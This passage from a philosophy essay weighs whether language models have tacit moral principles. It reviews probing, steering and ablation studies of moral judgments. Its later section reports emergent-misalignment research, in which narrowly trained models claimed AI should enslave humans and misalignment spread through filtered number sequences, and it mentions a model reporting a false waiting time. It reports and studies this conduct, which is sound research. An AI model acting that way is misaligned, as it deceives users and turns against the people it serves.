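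This reply shows that behaviour can still be evidence of knowledge. It doesn't show that knowledge consists in behaviour, since that claim fails if Block's machine is even conceivable. It also doesn't identify the general structure behind the behaviour. Quine already thought it beyond dispute that speakers have not learned each sentence separately, and asked which rules they had learned. A model that can't have stored every case could still rely on resemblance to a few million stored ones, or on thousands of narrow rules.

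How much the inner structure matters depends partly on why we attribute the principle. Someone who only wants to predict verdicts on familiar cases can treat List and Sum alike. A developer who wants to correct how they handle promises must distinguish them, because one correction will fix all ten verdicts in Sum but only one in List.

### Does a tacit principle count as knowledge?

Even if a model has the structure that Davies requires, "knowledge" may be the wrong word for it. One reason is that ordinary beliefs can serve many purposes. Evans compared a person who believes that some food is poisonous with a rat that has learned to avoid it. The person can avoid the food, warn her family, poison an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance. The rat only avoids it, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and it now stays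 away. Evans thought that tacit rules of language were similarly limited, because speakers use them only to speak and understand.

A moral principle in a language model may be less isolated. If a model has a mechanism that tracks whether someone extorted a promise, the same mechanism might help it predict that Maya will feel wronged, draft a fair contract, or write a convincing blackmailer. Researchers could switch the mechanism off and see which of these abilities suffer. If only the verdicts change, the model is more like the rat.

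Another objection to counting tacit knowledge as knowledge is that people can have it without the relevant concepts. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is, but speakers can follow a rule about noun phrases without having the concept of a noun phrase. The objection is weaker for language models' moral verdicts, because models can use the word "promise" in many contexts and explain what it means, although the mechanism behind their verdicts might not draw on that ability.

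Philosophers have also traditionally required that knowledge be justified. Thornton concludes that tacit grasp of a theory of meaning is not knowledge, because it has no connection to reasons, justification or concepts. Others think that a belief can be knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot defend it. Budding leaves this dispute aside and keeps the word "knowledge" mainly because Davies and AI researchers use it. Her claim is about what causes a model's behaviour, so it does not depend on whether that cause is called knowledge.

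Reliable agreement with its training text may be enough for a model to know English, but it is plausibly not enough for the model to know right from wrong. If nearly all English speakers put the adjective before the noun, that largely settles what is correct in English, whereas nearly everyone in a society can be wrong about slavery. A model trained on that society's verdicts could have a single mechanism behind all its approval of slavery, and so have a tacit principle in Davies's sense. It still would not know that slavery is permissible, because that is false.

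Moral knowledge may also require a grasp of reasons. A speaker doesn't need to know why English adjectives come before nouns, but if someone reliably excuses people who break extorted promises and has no idea why, something is missing. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing why, which they connect with grasping a principle that unifies many facts. A model that had learned only that threats cancel promises, and would still hold Maya to a promise she made while drunk, might have a tacit principle about extorted promises but little grasp of why they do not bind.

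## What has been found inside models when they make moral judgments?

Davies's main condition requires that one mechanism produce all of a model's verdicts on promises. To find out whether one does, researchers have to examine the model's internal activity. They can read information from it, or alter it and see whether the verdict changes.

After each layer, a language model holds a long row of numbers for every word, called the hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as whether a text is about loyalty. It computes

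score = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state, w is a row of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. We can picture w as a direction in the space of hidden states, with texts about loyalty lying further along it than other texts.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, the program List looks up each of its 100 verdicts separately. Its input contains a code for the act, so a probe could identify with perfect accuracy whether a case involves a promise, even though no part of List handles promises in general.

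Researchers can show that a common factor causes a model's verdicts only by changing the model's internal activity. In ablation, they remove a component's output or replace it with its average. In patching, they replace it with the same component's output from a run on a different text. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction w to the hidden state h, giving h + αw, where α sets the strength of the change.

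Interventions can also mislead. If we replaced the code for "promise" in List's input with the code for "lie", all ten verdicts on promises would change, because List would look up a different row for each case. We would have changed the description of each case, not a general rule about promises. To find such a rule, researchers have to intervene on the steps between the description of the case and the verdict.

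### Directions for six moral concerns

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used only probes to study three open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The probes covered the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 sentences about one concern from 32 matched neutral sentences. All six were nearly perfect on new sentences, even when applied to the model's earliest layers.

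The study focused on how the six directions relate. Their cosine similarity would be close to 1 if a model had only a general detector for moral content, and close to 0 if it had six unrelated detectors. In the smallest model the average was 0.26. Directions for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and topic, averaged 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models distinguish the moral concerns but also represent something the concerns share.

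This shared part may be less special than the comparison suggests. Tense and topic are largely unrelated, so we would not expect their directions to be similar. Directions for related concepts, such as six sports or six illnesses, might well share a component too. The shared part could also reflect emotion, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test for this.

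It is also unclear how much the directions reflect the model and how much they reflect the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions from thirty scenarios validated by psychologists. The old and new directions for the same concern had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different concerns within each set of texts had an average similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6. On average, then, directions for different concerns from the same texts were more alike than directions for the same concern from different texts. This is partly because there were only five new scenarios per concern, and because comparing every concern with the same neutral texts inflates the similarities within a set. But a direction for care that changes this much with the examples is a poor candidate for the model's own concept of care.

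Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would take hours. If models built such dilemmas from their parts, as someone with contributory principles might, the direction for a dilemma about care and authority should be a mixture of the directions for care and authority. Those two directions accounted for an average of only 12% of the dilemma direction, though this was more than the 4% for two unrelated directions.

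According to Reblitz-Richardson, most of the remaining 88% encodes the conflict itself. But it could also reflect differences in format, since the dilemmas were brief stories and the other moral sentences were plain statements, or noise, since each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs.

These findings don't show that models have a separate mechanism for each moral principle, or a general one for moral evaluation. The probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones rather than right acts from wrong ones, so even a perfect direction for loyalty could only be used to tell whether a text is about loyalty.

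### Pushing a model towards care or authority

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) both read and steered the hidden states of 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, they averaged the hidden states for about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about breaches of ordinary social norms. This baseline is better than neutral text because subtracting it removes what moral and social rules have in common.

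They describe the resulting directions as highly separable, but the figures are modest. In the typical base model (one without chatbot training), the authority direction ranked a real Reddit post about authority above a comparison post 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was 56%, and guessing would give 50%. The loyalty and authority foundations were also very hard to tell apart in all 14 models.

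In the steering experiment, the researchers added each direction to the model's hidden state while it answered a questionnaire about its moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction steadily raised the score for the matching foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points.

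The 68 successes are less impressive than they sound because, for each combination, the researchers searched all the layers and picked the one with the strongest response in the right direction. A random direction would raise the score at about half of the layers, and small pushes tend to have roughly proportional effects, so a search over thirty or more layers would often find a steady rise for a random direction too. Running random directions through the same search would show how much larger the effects of the moral directions are.

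Yu and colleagues ran a further test that avoids part of this problem. They steered models along the difference between care and authority and measured the effect on a different questionnaire, about values such as universalism and tradition. Psychologists would expect a push towards care to raise universalism and lower tradition, so a direction that only made the model pick higher numbers would fail this test. The change had the expected sign in 64 of 84 cases, against 42 expected by chance, although some of the measures overlap. Predictions about political ideology held in only 4 of 14 models.

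This is some evidence that models have separate internal representations for broad families of moral concerns. But a family such as care is much broader than a principle about promises, and the questionnaires asked about values in general. In the earlier work on moral hypocrisy, models' answers to such general questions hardly predicted their verdicts on particular acts.

### The same components judge theft and bad manners

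The most careful study of verdicts, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), starts from a weakness in earlier work. A component that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to moral content, to judgments of any kind about conduct, or just to the word "morally".

To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, with one phrase better than the other. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs whose ratings largely matched the intended category.

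| What makes one version better | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
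| No judgment of conduct | 40 | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought |

The study tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each model completed the phrases with and without the word "morally". Its verdict was the total probability it gave to 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus the total it gave to 14 negative words, such as "wrong".

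The components they studied are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Even the smallest Llama model has 512. To measure a head's effect, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase, copied in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how far the verdict moved. Nearly every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones, which would have made nearly every head look moral. They therefore calculated each head's share of the total for a pair:

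share = |effect of the head| / sum of |effects of all heads|.

The researchers had picked the ten heads in each model that most clearly favoured moral cases in an earlier set of moral pairs. They then compared the share of these ten heads on the new moral pairs with their share on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the heads specialise in morality. Across the models, the ratio averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Any bias from choosing the heads for their effect on moral cases should have raised the ratio.

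The models' moral judgments also depend partly on these heads. Replacing the heads' output with its average shrank the gap between the better and worse versions of moral pairs by about 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it. The gap shrank slightly more for the other four standards, by 28% and 21%. The effect was larger on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a published benchmark whose scenarios include training an enormous dog to shake hands and smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

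A further test used phrases in which something good or bad happens to someone, such as winning or losing a village raffle. The heads contributed the same share as in judgments of conduct, provided the word "morally" was absent. This looks like one general mechanism that helps decide whether something is good or bad by any standard.

A model can have a general evaluator and still follow moral principles. Sum stores a separate number for promises, yet removing the one instruction that adds its numbers would spoil every verdict. List must also have a part that fetches and displays the stored mark, and removing it would have the same effect. The ten heads could be like either of these parts, so we can't infer from their generality whether the model is more like Sum or List. Any principle about promises would be in whatever gives the evaluator the information that breaking a promise is bad.

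Liga and colleagues' moral pairs cover harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property and loyalty, so they could be used to look for such a component, such as one that matters for honesty but not for property. The researchers did count the neurons (the network's smallest units) that respond differently to pairs about care than to other moral pairs, and found between 13 and 1,900. But a difference in topic would also produce such neurons, so the count is weak evidence about principles.

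### What is specifically moral

The models can usually identify which standard applies. When they were asked to complete "is a matter of", the standard they gave the highest probability matched the human raters' choice for 81 to 92% of the phrases, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. But this information has only a small effect on the verdict. Liga and colleagues found the direction associated with moral words in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, and either removed it or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of these models, this shrank the gap for moral pairs by 2 to 11%, and the gap for other pairs by less or not at all.

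So the category "moral" has a small causal effect of its own. But it is not a principle, because knowing that mocking a child is a moral matter doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

Some components that seemed to respond to moral content were mainly responding to the word "morally". The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a hidden state down into a few active "features" from a large learned set. In every set they examined, the features that had seemed to pick out moral prompts also responded to descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, if the phrase ended in "is morally". They were 70 to 99% as active on these phrases as on moral ones. Without the word, they were barely active even on moral phrases. A researcher who had compared only moral prompts ending in "morally" with neutral prompts ending in something else would have mistaken them for moral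 features.

Another comparison used "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. The models often judged the harm to someone else more severely, and never less. Yet removing the neurons that distinguish moral pairs from other pairs weakened both judgments about equally in most models. In the seatbelt example, those neurons seem to respond more to car safety than to someone else being at risk, so what makes the models judge harm to others more severely is still unknown.

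The ten heads account for only part of each verdict, and their effect is less reliable when a model chooses between two options instead of completing a sentence. In that format, only 6 of the 14 models showed a larger effect for moral pairs from removing the ten heads than from removing any of 20 random sets of heads. The chatbot versions completed raw text instead of answering a user. The models were modest in size, but the pattern was the same from 1 to 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. Outside researchers cannot run the same test on the leading companies' models because those companies do not release the weights.

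### Steering the response to context

A general evaluator also makes steering results harder to interpret. Liga and colleagues took pairs of better and worse versions about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence, and calculated a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for the worse versions from the average for the better ones. Adding this direction made all 14 models more favourable to everything, including the moral cases. When a researcher steers with a direction meant for one moral consideration, part of the effect may therefore come from changing the model's approval in general.

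This possibility matters for an experiment by Sauter and Schirmer, who had found that stated benefits, vivid suffering and family ties all make models more willing to break a rule. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the hidden state for the altered version of each dilemma and subtracted the one for the original. They then averaged these differences:

s = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ′ − hᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Here hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the hidden states for the original and altered versions of dilemma i. The weight wᵢ is the rise in the probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability did not rise.

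On 32 dilemmas not used to calculate s, adding s made the model respond more strongly to the alteration, and subtracting it weakened or reversed the response. Steering lowered the model's scores on tests of general abilities by 1 to 3 points. Instructing the model to ignore the alteration worked better than subtracting s for stated benefits, but worse for the other two alterations.

Something in the model's activity therefore controls how much it shifts, and the effect carries over to new dilemmas. We would expect this if a common factor lay behind, for example, all its responses to family ties. But the weights favour dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule, so s may represent the decision to break a rule as much as the reason for it. Sauter and Schirmer could check this by subtracting the direction for family ties in dilemmas about vivid suffering. If the model's response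 to suffering weakened just as much, the direction would not be specific to family.

### Training as an intervention

Researchers can also intervene by training a model, without first locating a component. If training on one kind of case changes the model's behaviour on many other kinds, something inside the model probably links them.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They discovered it in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and some claimed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in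 Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

The shared cause might be a bad principle or a general trait, such as a tendency to behave like a villain. If it is a principle, it must be a broad one, something like "harm people". If the model had learned only that it may secretly harm the people it works for, we would expect it to sabotage other tasks but not to form new opinions about enslaving humanity. A trait need not involve a principle, since we can predict much of what a film villain will do without supposing that he follows one.

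Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found evidence for a trait in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. The sarcasm suggests a trait rather than a principle, because villains are often sarcastic and a principle in favour of harming people wouldn't make a model sarcastic.

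Misalignment can even spread through training examples without any moral content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. It can't have worked out a moral principle from the numbers, because they describe no acts. But a principle could still have been passed on another way. If both models started from similar weights, training the second to imitate the first might copy whatever changes made the first misbehave, including any principle it had learned.

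Researchers also disagree about whether the trait is a persona, a character that the model adopts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a rival explanation by Wyse and colleagues, that the trained models follow instructions more readily and perceive hostile intent more often. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) looks for the cause in the model before the harmful training, when it may already represent the narrow examples and the wider misbehaviour as similar. If so, the bad behaviour spreads because of that similarity, and explaining it requires neither a principle nor a persona.

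All of these experiments also concern what models do more than what they judge to be right. A model that writes insecure code might still call it wrong, just as OLMo-3 judged that Dana should report the true waiting time and then reported a false one. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models' assessments of themselves tracked how misaligned they had become, so at least some models seem able to recognise bad behaviour as bad. To learn about moral principles, researchers would have to ask the models for verdicts before and after the harmful training, including on cases such as Maya's.

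Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, came closer to testing for principles by giving different models the same requests and varying only the ethical theory behind the answers. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that would help with anything and wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, Kantian duty, virtue, and subordination to humans. Another model revised harmful answers to fit each constitution. In one example, a user asks whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, and the revised answer declines to help. The researchers then trained a copy of Mistral on 500 revised answers about a single kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts, and 500 ordinary helpful answers.

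All the narrowly trained models became safer in general, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had removed from the training examples. A general readiness to refuse harmful requests could explain this, but it would not explain why the models also adopted the outlook of their own constitution. For example, the model trained on consequentialist answers about a single kind of harm agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

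This result fits an explanation by principles better than any result in the work on misalignment does, though Del Pinal and colleagues explain it by personas. They think that the model's original training text contained many ethical outlooks, and that the new training draws one of them out. The two explanations are compatible, since a Kantian character would presumably judge by Kantian principles. A more serious doubt is that the models were tested only on which statements they would endorse. The revised answers may have contained words such as "duty" or "outcome", and the models may have learned to use those words without learning to judge by the principles behind them. If they did learn the principles, the consequentialist model should excuse Maya for staying in bed when her neighbour finds a free lift and arrives early, and the Kantian one should not.
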